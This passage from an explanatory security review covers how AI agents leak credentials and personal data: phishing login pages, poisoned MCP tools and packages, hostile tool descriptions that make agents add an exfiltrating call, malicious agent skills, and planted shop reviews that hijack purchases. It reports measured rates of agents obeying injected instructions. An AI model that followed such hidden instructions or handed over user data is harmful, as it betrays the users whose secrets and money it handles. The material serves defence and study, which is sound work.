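Counting copied values also misses secrets that an agent can reveal by what it clicks, as Claude did in the Memory Heist. In the sessions behind *AgentTell* (2026), a browsing agent learns a secret on one website and then does a task on another, where some available actions would reveal the secret and a more general one would not. *AgentTell* also cites a finding that web agents overshare about five times more through actions than through typed text.

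### Are passwords still better protected?

Dong and colleagues' test included no passwords, so it can't show whether the old pattern persists. *AgentCIScope* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that it does. Agents built on Claude models and GPT-6 generally protected passwords, social security numbers, passport numbers and card details better than booking details, personal preferences and messages. Much of the leaked data ended up in everyday apps such as WhatsApp, Google Docs and calendars.

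*PrivDrift* (2026) reports a similar split in conversations without tools. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, withheld social security and card numbers far more often than email addresses and phone numbers, though the user had disclosed all of them in private. In every model, leakage was strongly associated with the type of secret (Cramér's V of 0.59 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1). The models seem to react more to the recognisable format of a card number than to the user having shared it in confidence.

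Not every capable model gives ordinary details away. *AskWearables* (2026) tested models on health data from wearable devices, and in one test the title of a workout contained hostile text. Models leaked data in 72% of runs when the title was already in their context, and in none when they needed another tool call to see it. But the leaks across these tests came from open-weight models. Three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any condition.

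Agents also leak passwords when a page gives them an ordinary reason to enter one. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models synthetic account details and asked them to sign in at a link, which sometimes led to a phishing page (a fake or unsafe login page). The agents submitted account data to such pages in 19.9% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate of the seven, and 76.7% with the small Llama-3.1-8B. After logging in, they also filled in a second page that asked for identity and financial details. The pages requested this data through forms, without any injected commands.

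The same models leaked far less when they were sorting an inbox and nobody had asked them to log in. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but much of that drop came from inaction, since it also left 88.3% of the legitimate requests undone.

Some of these leaks are also less serious than sending a password to a thief's website. One of the eight kinds of unsafe page had the correct address but an unencrypted connection, which is still dangerous. When asked to sign in, Opus 4.8 submitted data to 90.6% of these pages. If the eight kinds were equally common, this kind accounts for about 11 percentage points of Opus 4.8's 31% leak rate.

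Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, tested six models on 363 rebuilt scam websites and got a very different result. The models went ahead in only 2% of the scams that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 28% of those that asked for a payment. They never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase supplied in the user's instruction.

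GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in both studies. It leaked data in 49.9% of Ahmed and colleagues' sign-in runs and fell for 6% of Wu and colleagues' credential-phishing sites, so better models don't explain the gap. The study designs probably matter more. Wu and colleagues made sure that a sign of fraud appeared on the site before the agent's final action. Ahmed and colleagues often changed only a character or two in the address, and the user had asked the agent to log in there. Agents refuse to email a password to a stranger because the request looks wrong, but entering a password on a login page is normal, so the agent has to notice that the page is fake.

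## How does a poisoned tool or package steal data through an agent?

A more careful model might avoid typing a password into a fake login page, but a poisoned component can steal the password even when the model makes no mistake. What an attacker gets depends on where the component runs. An email tool handles every message sent through it, and a package on the user's own computer can usually read whatever the user can, including saved keys and passwords. A tool's description can't access any data itself, but an attacker can use it to make the model hand over data from the user's other tools.

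### How the component gets in

An attacker can publish a lookalike of a component people want. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets anyone publish under a name nobody has taken. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a package that had the same name as the official MCP server for GitHub, but without the prefix that identifies the publisher. People who left out the prefix by mistake installed a program that sent out their computer's name and the folder they were working in.

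Attackers also fake a lookalike's reputation. The security company Straiker traced a hostile copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The attackers listed their own fake accounts as contributors, left out the original author, and got the copy into a public registry alongside genuine tools. A registry listing is weak evidence that a server is genuine. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers. Some of these servers were on expired domains, and anyone who registers one of those domains can run the server that agents connect to.

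The agent may find the lookalike on its own. Another security company, Island, tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, and all three brought up malicious projects from one campaign without being given a link.

A component can also be harmless when people install it and become malicious in a later update, which many programs fetch automatically. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have done this with agent skills, cloning popular ones and later adding code to steal credentials. An attacker can instead steal a trusted publisher's login or upload key and release the malicious update under the component's real name, from the publisher's own account.

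### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. It maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email through the service, but says it had not published this server on npm. On 15 September 2025, somebody else published a copy there under the name postmark-mcp.

Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address belonging to the package's author. A second database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

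Suppose a company's assistant used the tool to send a customer a password reset link. The model wrote a tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The tool's code added a blind copy to the package's author, sent the message, and returned a confirmation that showed only the customer's address and the subject. An employee required to approve every tool call would not have seen the blind copy, because the code added it after the model wrote the call.

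Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) correctly attributes the theft to a backdoor in the code, not an attack through prompts. No model was deceived, although Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, writes as if the tool had told the assistant to copy everything to a strange address and the assistant had obeyed.

Koi also describes a well-regarded developer whose tool had become part of other people's daily work, and warns about tools that stay legitimate for months. But by Snyk's dates, the package went from its first release to version 1.0.18 in two days, which looks more like a planned impersonation than a trusted developer turning malicious.

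Koi estimated that the package was stealing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The calculation has two steps:

- 1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Of the three inputs to Koi's estimate, only the download count comes from a record. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which is consistent with Koi's weekly figure because the package was online for about ten days at most. Some of those downloads came before the hostile version, and download counts generally include automated systems and repeat installations, so 300 active copies may not mean 300 organisations. Koi acknowledges that the other two inputs are guesses. The estimate is proportional to each of them, so if 2% of the downloads were in active use, it would fall to 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Snyk counted any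 stolen messages, and the real number could be far below Koi's range.

The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but existing copies kept sending out emails, including attachments, until somebody uninstalled them.

### Later thefts reached further

postmark-mcp could steal only the email that passed through it. In 2026 attackers used components that could search the whole computer.

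LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. It has over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers had compromised the scanner, which exposed a key for uploading to PyPI. They used the key to upload their versions directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

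The hostile code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found, and sent it to the attackers. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. People and automated systems download LiteLLM about 88,000 times in an average 40-minute period, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it, so someone who installed one of those could have also received the malicious version.

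Two months later, attackers published a hostile version of Nx Console, an extension with more than 2.2 million installations for the code editor VS Code. VentureBeat reports that the hostile version collected login tokens for services such as GitHub and the password manager 1Password, and targeted the settings file of Claude Code. The Nx team removed that version within 11 minutes.

*Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that the security company Apiiro had found MCP servers posing as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. A user had to download one from GitHub and connect an agent to it. In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so a request to approve that call would have come too late to stop it. One part of the malware stole data, and another replaced copied cryptocurrency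 addresses with the attackers' own, so that a user who pasted one would pay the attackers.

The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but this amount is not confirmed as victims' losses, and Apiiro published no victim count. Apiiro has firmer evidence of how users found the tools. One of the campaign's projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fake.

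### How a tool description affects other tasks

Unlike these thefts, tool poisoning depends on the model. The harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into the context, often in the system prompt next to the developer's instructions, so the model reads even the descriptions of tools it doesn't need. If a hotel-booking assistant also has a currency converter, hostile text in the converter's description can change how the assistant handles the user's inbox, even if the user never asks to convert money.

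Honest tool descriptions also contain instructions, such as when to use the tool and what to do first. An attacker who writes a tool description can therefore put malicious instructions where the model normally receives legitimate ones, whereas an attacker using a web page has to get the model to treat information as an instruction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, compared this attack with others on MCP tools. They gave ten models 65 everyday tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, and added hostile tools or data to make 2,000 test cases. The tools really ran, and the researchers checked afterwards whether the attacker's goal had been met, for example whether a file had changed. Across 12 types of attack, the average success rate was 40.35%. The five types that used only one method had these results:

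| Where the attacker intervened | Average ASR, ten models | ASR, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary field in a tool's arguments | 76.50% | 98.75% |
| Tool's result, posing as the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| Tool's result, posing as an error message | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| Tool's description | 20.21% | 48.85% |
| Data that an honest tool retrieved | 20.00% | 30.00% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a malicious tool's results, but it followed hostile descriptions in nearly half of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed hostile descriptions even more often, in 67% and 52% of cases. The other seven models did so in at most 18% of cases, so the average is low even though three of the ten models have a serious weakness.

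The highest figure in the table covers cases where a tool had a field for information it didn't need and the model filled it in. The figure is less alarming than it looks, because the field in Zhang and colleagues' printed example is for the name of the language model, which is much less sensitive than a password. Still, the result fits other evidence that agents put unnecessary personal data into tool calls when nobody has attacked them.

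Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. Across the ten models, the correlation between the share of user tasks completed under attack and the attack success rate is about 0.8. One likely reason is that the attacker's goals also require tool calls, so a model that is bad at using tools often fails to carry them out. GPT-5 is the main exception. It completed 84% of the tasks, the second-highest share, but its average attack success rate of 37% was slightly below the overall average.

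### Log-To-Leak: an extra call after the work is done

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies one use of tool poisoning. The user has connected the agent to a legitimate service, such as PayPal, and also to an MCP server that the attacker runs. The attacker cannot see what PayPal returns, but the agent can, so the attacker changes the description of one of their own tools to make the agent pass the information on. After the last call the task requires, the agent makes one more, which gives the attacker the user's request, the name of the service, the service's response and the agent's answer.

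The researchers used 555 requests to test four models with five services: PayPal, GitHub, the map service Mapbox, a source of stock market data and a browser tool. In two of the 20 combinations of model and service, GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, so it could neither do the task nor leak anything. In the other 18, the model made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and the rate was at least 80% in 15 of those combinations. When the model made the call, 77% to 96% of the four pieces of information were accurate, depending on the combination.

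The PayPal tasks included invoices, subscriptions and disputes. An attack barely changed how many of them the agents completed:

| Model | Runs with the extra call | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 76.8% | 77.8% |

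In 16 of the 18 combinations, the completion rate changed by at most 6.63 percentage points, and the largest of these changes was an improvement. Six of the 16 are weak evidence that an attack doesn't disrupt tasks, however, because the agents completed those stock market or browser tasks less than a quarter of the time even without an attack. In the other two combinations, GPT-5 on GitHub and on Mapbox, completion fell by 21.5 and 18.4 points, so a user might have noticed something wrong, though not necessarily suspected a leak.

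These rates apply only if the user has connected the attacker's server and the agent can make the extra call without separate approval. They don't measure how often people install such servers. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for models sold in late 2026. The newest models that Hu and colleagues tried were GPT-5.1 in the programming tool Cursor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's desktop app. Both made the extra call, but each was tested in only one setup, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often the attack works on them.

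Common defences did little. Without a defence, GPT-4o made the extra call in 62.64% of its GitHub runs. Prompt sandwiching, which places reminders of the user's task around other text, reduced this to 59.58%, and having a language model check the descriptions first reduced it to 55.38%. A detector called DataSentinel classified all 100 hostile descriptions as safe. Another detector caught 91 of the 100 but also flagged 136 of 159 honest ones, presumably because honest descriptions contain instructions too. Hu and colleagues recommend that the software around the model authorise such calls separately, but they did not test this.

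### Why a completed task is no sign of safety

A poisoned tool can steal data even when the user's task succeeds. The attacker benefits from that success, because a user who gets an error may investigate or uninstall the tool. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, could keep collecting email only as long as the tool kept sending it.

The published rates show the minimum share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack also succeeds. If the agent completes the task in a share U of runs and the attack succeeds in a share A, both happen in at least U + A − 1 of them. For GPT-5 on PayPal, U was 87.3% and A was 100%, so both happened in 87.3% of runs, and every completed task also leaked data. In MCP Security Bench, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86.37% of tasks under attack, and 60.94% of attacks succeeded. If the two averages cover the same runs, both happened in at least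 47% of them.

Detecting a leak requires checking what both the agent and its components did. A complete log of tool calls would reveal the extra call in Log-To-Leak, but it would have looked normal for postmark-mcp, because the tool added the blind copy after the model made its request. Snyk told users to check their email logs instead. For LiteLLM, the signs were a suspicious file on the computer and network traffic to an unfamiliar server.

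### What pinning, verification and review would have caught

Three ordinary precautions in software development apply to these cases. Version pinning specifies the exact version to install, so that a new release doesn't arrive automatically. Publisher verification checks that a component comes from the organisation it appears to come from. Reviewing an update means examining what changed before installing it. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that, after the postmark-mcp theft, Koi advised using official repositories, reading the source code and checking the changes in every update.

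| Case | Pinning | Publisher verification | Review of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Only for people who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier | Yes: Postmark had published no MCP server on npm | Yes: the theft was in one added line |
| LiteLLM | Yes, at a version before the attack | No: the upload came through the real project's account | Yes, if the reviewer examined the package itself |
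| Nx Console | Yes, at a version before the attack | No: it was the real extension | Yes, if installation waited for the review |
| Fake cryptocurrency tools | No, if the first copy was hostile | Probably, by asking the exchange | No, if the first copy was hostile |
| Log-To-Leak | No, if the description was hostile from the start | Only if the attacker posed as somebody else | Only if the reviewer also read the descriptions |

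The LiteLLM attack provides the best evidence for pinning, which means specifying the exact versions of a program's dependencies. The project pinned the dependencies in its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, and customers who used that image were unaffected. People who ran the ordinary installation command during the attack without specifying a version could get the hostile one.

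A reviewer who read only LiteLLM's public source code would have missed the attack, because the attackers changed only the package on PyPI. Specifying a version number doesn't fully protect developers either if someone can add a new file to an old release. Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Developers can also record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and refuse any file that doesn't match.

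Pinning also keeps out security fixes until somebody chooses a new version. Willison suggests a compromise called a dependency cooldown, which means waiting a few days before installing a release in the hope that somebody else will discover any attack. A one-day delay would have been enough for LiteLLM and Nx Console, whose hostile versions were available for about 40 and 11 minutes. Users of postmark-mcp would have needed a longer delay, because Snyk reported the theft on 25 September, eight days after the hostile version appeared. Small packages may need a longer wait because fewer people watch them.

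Checking the publisher would have been the simplest way to prevent the postmark-mcp theft, because a company could have looked in Postmark's official documentation and found that the package wasn't there. This check doesn't help when an attacker hijacks the real publisher's account, so publishers have to protect their accounts. Telnyx, a communications company that the same attackers hit soon after LiteLLM, adopted a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishing. According to Akamai, it removes the long-lived upload credentials that an attacker could steal. An attacker who controls the system that builds the releases might still be able to publish a malicious one.

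None of these precautions works well against a hostile description from a publisher who uses their own name. Pinning can freeze a description that is part of an installed package, but if a tool runs on its maker's server, the maker can change the description at any time. The harness would have to store the description the user accepted and ask again if it changed. Even that doesn't help if the first description is hostile and goes unrecognised. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check descriptions, it marked only 11% of the hostile ones as unsafe.

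## How common are malicious agent skills, and do scanners catch them?

Agent skills are even harder to review than tool descriptions, because most of a skill is text that the model is supposed to obey. Researchers have searched several public collections for malicious skills, and their headline figures range from about one in a thousand skills to one in five.

### What a skill contains and how it spreads

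Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and other files.

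An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full instructions. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it. Only the script's output enters the context, so the model may never see the code.

Installing a skill usually gives it lasting permission to use whatever the agent can use. In December 2025, the security team Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that appeared to convert images to GIFs but also ran real ransomware. A skill's developer can list the tools it may use, but Li and colleagues note that Claude Code applies this list while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

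Most skills reach users through public registries. Two of these, skills.rest and SkillsMP, automatically index skills posted on GitHub. ClawHub, the main registry for the agent OpenClaw, takes uploads, and in early 2026 it accepted them from any account more than a week old.

### Why written instructions escape code scanners

Conventional scanners look for known malware or suspicious code, but a skill can steal data through written instructions alone. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. The theft resembles postmark-mcp's, except that the attacker needed no code.

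Another skill was a copy of a legitimate presentation tool with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files.

Tools that detect prompt injection have a different problem, because many look for instructions where only data belongs, and a skill consists of instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six such tools on skills. One of them, DataSentinel, flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills, though it had flagged none of the 100 hostile tool descriptions in Hu and colleagues' test. A scanner has to judge whether an action fits the skill's stated purpose, since a deployment tool may need to run commands that a recipe finder doesn't.

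Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the problems in the malicious skills they studied (532 of 632) in SKILL.md files. These files can contain commands as well as text meant to persuade the agent, and only 209 of the 632 problems were of the kinds they class as instruction-level attacks. At least 323 of the 532 were therefore something else, such as a command to download and run a program, which a code scanner could detect if it also read the documentation.

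### Three searches for malicious skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They flagged 4,287 as suspicious using pattern matching and a language model that checked the written instructions. They then ran each flagged skill for up to a minute in an isolated environment containing fake keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

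Of the 157 malicious skills, 107 (68.2%) sought credentials, 90 (57.3%) had a way to send data out, and 67 had both features. One publisher produced 85 of the 157, mostly from one template, by impersonating well-known brands. Without that publisher, the malicious share of the collection falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that their test had missed real attacks in 1.9% of them. At that rate, there would be about 78 more malicious skills. The researchers classed another 93.2% of the sample as having triggers that had not fired during the test. If all such skills were malicious, the share of malicious skills would be about 4%. That seems unlikely, because the classification has no category for harmless skills, which pattern matching often flags by mistake.

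Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, searched 134,934 skills on LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. They reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. Another 80 were hacking tools that did not attack their own user, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 121. The published precision of 83% leaves out the hacking tools and the disputed cases. With the disputed cases included, precision would be between 47% (if all were harmless) and 90% (if all were malicious).

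Some of the 131 had words such as "stealer" in their titles and may have been tests. The other 82 were disguised as useful tools, and Etteib and colleagues grouped them by main goal:

| Main goal | Hidden malicious skills |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials and other secrets | 35 |
| Install malware | 34 |
| Disable safety controls | 4 |
| Monitor conversations | 4 |
| Connect the agent to an attacker's server | 3 |
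| Inject hidden instructions | 2 |

Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the instructions required the user or agent to first install a supposed helper program that contained the harmful code, so the skill itself could look clean. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills, and 35% of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

These percentages reflect a few large campaigns more than malicious skills in general. The researchers started from publicly reported cases and then looked for more skills by the same accounts, which over-represents prolific attackers. They also did not check a representative sample of ClawHub, so their collection can't show how common malicious skills are.

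### ClawHavoc, and why the estimates differ so much

On 1 February 2026 Koi, the company that had discovered the postmark-mcp theft, disclosed ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub. Attackers had uploaded skills with names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for online services. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

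In March, Cisco reported a lower count of over 800 skills, or roughly 20% of the registry, according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026). That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. Snyk's survey of ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues cite, covered almost the same number of skills but confirmed far fewer malicious payloads.

| Count | Registry | Malicious | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
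| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues, total | Three marketplaces | 131 | 134,934 | 0.10% |
| Etteib and colleagues, ClawHub only | ClawHub | 48 | 30,228 | 0.16% |
| Snyk | ClawHub | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Cisco | ClawHub | Over 800 | About 4,000 (implied) | About 20% |

Much of the gap between 0.16% and 20% comes from the choice of registry. The ClawHavoc campaign hit ClawHub, a small registry of 4,000 skills. Liu and colleagues searched two much larger registries that the campaign had not targeted in the same way. If ClawHub's skills were added to their collection, including the 800 that Cisco counted as malicious, 957 of 102,380 skills would be malicious, or 0.93%.

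The percentage also depends on the date, because ClawHub grew quickly. By the time of *MalSkillBench* in June 2026, it listed more than 64,000 skills. Even if nobody had removed the 800, they would have made up only 1.25% of the registry.

Different standards of proof probably explain some of the remaining difference between the counts. Snyk's and Cisco's counts differ tenfold, even though the registry was about the same size for both. Cisco counted skills that belonged to a campaign, whereas Snyk counted confirmed payloads. Liu and colleagues were stricter still, requiring suspicious behaviour in a test and agreement between two reviewers. But ClawHub's contents were changing at the time, so the counts may also cover different skills.

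The 20% figure is therefore best read as a brief peak on one registry, and the figures near 0.1% as minimums, because detectors can miss malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues' detector, for example, caught only 11 of 21 in a laboratory test. None of these percentages measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they count every skill equally, regardless of how many users it has.

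### Theft and carelessness

Some skills expose credentials by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP. They ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials and compared their behavior with their documentation. They found 520 skills (3.1%) that exposed credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose.

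The most common mistake was leaving debugging messages in the code, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 careless errors. A developer testing a script may print a login token to the screen. When an agent runs the same script, the token enters the model's context, where an injected instruction could make the model reveal it. Another 107 skills had credentials written into their files, but many of these credentials were probably the developer's own, which puts the developer at risk more than the user.

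The 83 deliberate cases are 0.49% of the sample, more than twice the 0.19% that Liu and colleagues had confirmed on the same registry a month earlier. Chen and colleagues' figure could be higher because they included older skills that were no longer active, because they ran the suspicious skills through a working agent for up to two minutes, or both.

### What scanners catch

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills themselves to cover attacks that are rare on registries, and ran each of these to check that it worked. The harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags.

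| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | False alarms, harmless skills | Recall, 703 skills from ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | At least 92% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

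VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, did far better on the ClawHub skills because most of them delivered malware. It detected 99.3% of skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. A test using only ClawHub skills would have overstated how well it detects malicious skills in general.

Several scanners that use language models were worse at detecting attacks in written instructions than in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and only 35.8% of skills meant to slant the agent's answers. In *MalSkillBench*'s detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of instruction-based attacks, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on them. The main weakness of Sentry's scanner is false alarms.

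False alarms matter a great deal when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, close to Liu and colleagues' rate. Sentry's scanner would catch about 157 of them but also flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 150 would be genuine. VirusTotal would raise about 135 alarms, about 35 of them genuine, and miss the other 125 malicious skills. If a fifth of the registry were malicious, as Cisco reported for ClawHub, about half of Sentry's alarms would be genuine.

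In September 2026, Ou and colleagues compared scanners using small language models, most of which could run on a user's own computer. Their test included Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills. SkillWard had caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, but it caught only 7.1% of the 157. AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3%, with false alarms on 16.7% of harmless skills. The researchers' own scanner, SkillLite, caught 73.7%, with 4.8% false alarms, and took 19 seconds per skill instead of 94. Neither of these two is clearly better overall, because SkillLite is faster and raises fewer false alarms but misses about twice as many malicious skills.

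A scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on its settings. Cisco's scanner caught 7.2% of the 157 malicious skills with fixed rules alone and 81.5% with a language model. Etteib and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught only 15% and 20% of 65 malicious skills, but they describe both as keyword scanners, so they may have tested them without a language model. Their comparison also favours their own methods, because the 65 came from skills those methods had flagged.

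Scanners can't detect hostile content that is added to an outside page after the scan. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill that sent agents to an outside documentation page, and added hostile content to that page only after the skill had passed review. No scanner they tried flagged the skill. Li and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or 12.5%, relied on untrusted outside instructions. Most of these skills may be harmless, but whoever controls the outside page can change what the agent reads without changing the skill.

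### What changed after ClawHavoc

Guo and colleagues report that ClawHub was screening skills by June 2026, but they describe moderation on public skill platforms in general as lightweight. Li and colleagues, whose account runs to August, say the major marketplaces still required no security review before publication. Neither group describes ClawHub's screening in detail or reports whether the one-week account rule changed.

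Registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported and all 83 that Chen and colleagues reported. But removal doesn't delete copies that people have already installed, because a skill is an ordinary folder on the user's computer and the format provides no way to recall it.

One malicious skill in a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh recorded more than 1.7 million installations, although attackers can inflate such counts. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained on users' machines, in other repositories and on sites that had mirrored the listing. Chen and colleagues traced another attacker's code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

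Deleting a skill's folder may not be enough either. The skill can write instructions into files that the agent reads at the start of every session, and those instructions stay behind.

### Mostly credentials, and few purchases

Credentials appear in these findings much more often than other personal data. Etteib and colleagues found four hidden skills that monitored conversations, and a cryptocurrency-trading assistant that sent its user's personal details to an outside server. The malware installers could also steal files or messages once running, but the studies classify them by how they attack rather than by everything they take.

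Unauthorized purchases are rarer still. Etteib and colleagues list payment fraud as one method used by a group of four skills, but give no case of an agent buying something its user didn't want. Many of the cryptocurrency skills that Guo and colleagues collected stole wallet keys or other credentials, and a thief with a wallet's key can spend the money without the agent's help.

The studies' methods also make credential theft easier to find than other harms. Liu and colleagues planted fake keys in their test environment, so theft of a key was easier to recognise than theft of an address or a medical record. Neither their list of 13 attack patterns nor the list of 15 behaviours in *MalSkillBench* has a separate category for unauthorised purchases. Both lists have broader labels, such as "behavior manipulation" and "goal hijacking", that would cover a skill steering an agent towards one seller,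 but the published totals for those labels don't show whether any skill did this.

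## How can an agent be led to buy something its user did not want?

The searches for malicious skills found almost no unwanted purchases, but agents have had little chance to make them. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) reports that the head of a technology research firm told an industry panel in June 2026 that customers still couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because retailers had tried to block shopping agents. The best evidence therefore comes from simulated shops, where an agent can complete a checkout without spending real money.

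### Four kinds of unwanted purchase

An agent can buy an item nobody requested, change the details of an order, choose a more expensive or worse substitute, or pay the wrong party. An attacker can cause any of these with an injected instruction. Misleading sales content alone can cause most of them, because the agent still makes the choice but bases it on false or one-sided information.

| Unwanted purchase | With an injected instruction | With misleading sales content alone |
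|---|---|---|
| Item nobody requested | A planted review says that every order must be placed three times | The shop puts a donation in the cart |
| Changed order | A planted review gives a new delivery address | The shop preselects an upgrade |
| Dearer or worse substitute | A planted review sends agents to another product | The shop lists a sponsored product first, or shows a fee only at the end |
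| Payment to the wrong party | A planted review sends agents to another site to pay | A fake shop looks genuine |

To make an agent send an order to a stranger's address, an attacker almost always has to plant an instruction, because ordinary sales content gives the agent no reason to change the address. Attempts to make the agent buy a different product are harder to classify. A planted review may tell agents to buy another product, or it may only claim that the other product is better, as many honest reviews do. A detector that looks for commands is likely to miss the second kind of review.

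### Hostile reviews in a working shop

Wang and colleagues ran StakeBench, the most detailed test of these attacks, in a working online shop with search, reviews, a cart and a checkout. The attacker could write only where reviewers and sellers can on a real marketplace, such as reviews, star ratings and product details. The attacker could not add pop-ups, rearrange the page or change the agent's own instructions.

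The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and filled in each one for 12 product categories, which made 264 cases. Thirteen templates were indirect injections planted in reviews. The other nine put the attack directly in the user's request, to show what a much more powerful attacker could do. The agents were BrowserUse, which runs a single loop, and NanoBrowser, which has separate parts for planning and navigation. Each agent ran every case three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs.

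An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out, for example by completing the checkout for the attacker's product. GPT-5 judged this from the agent's recorded actions and the shop's final state. People reviewed half of the runs and agreed with GPT-5 on attack success 90.66% of the time.

| Agent and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that disrupted the user's task | Direct attacks that succeeded |
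|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
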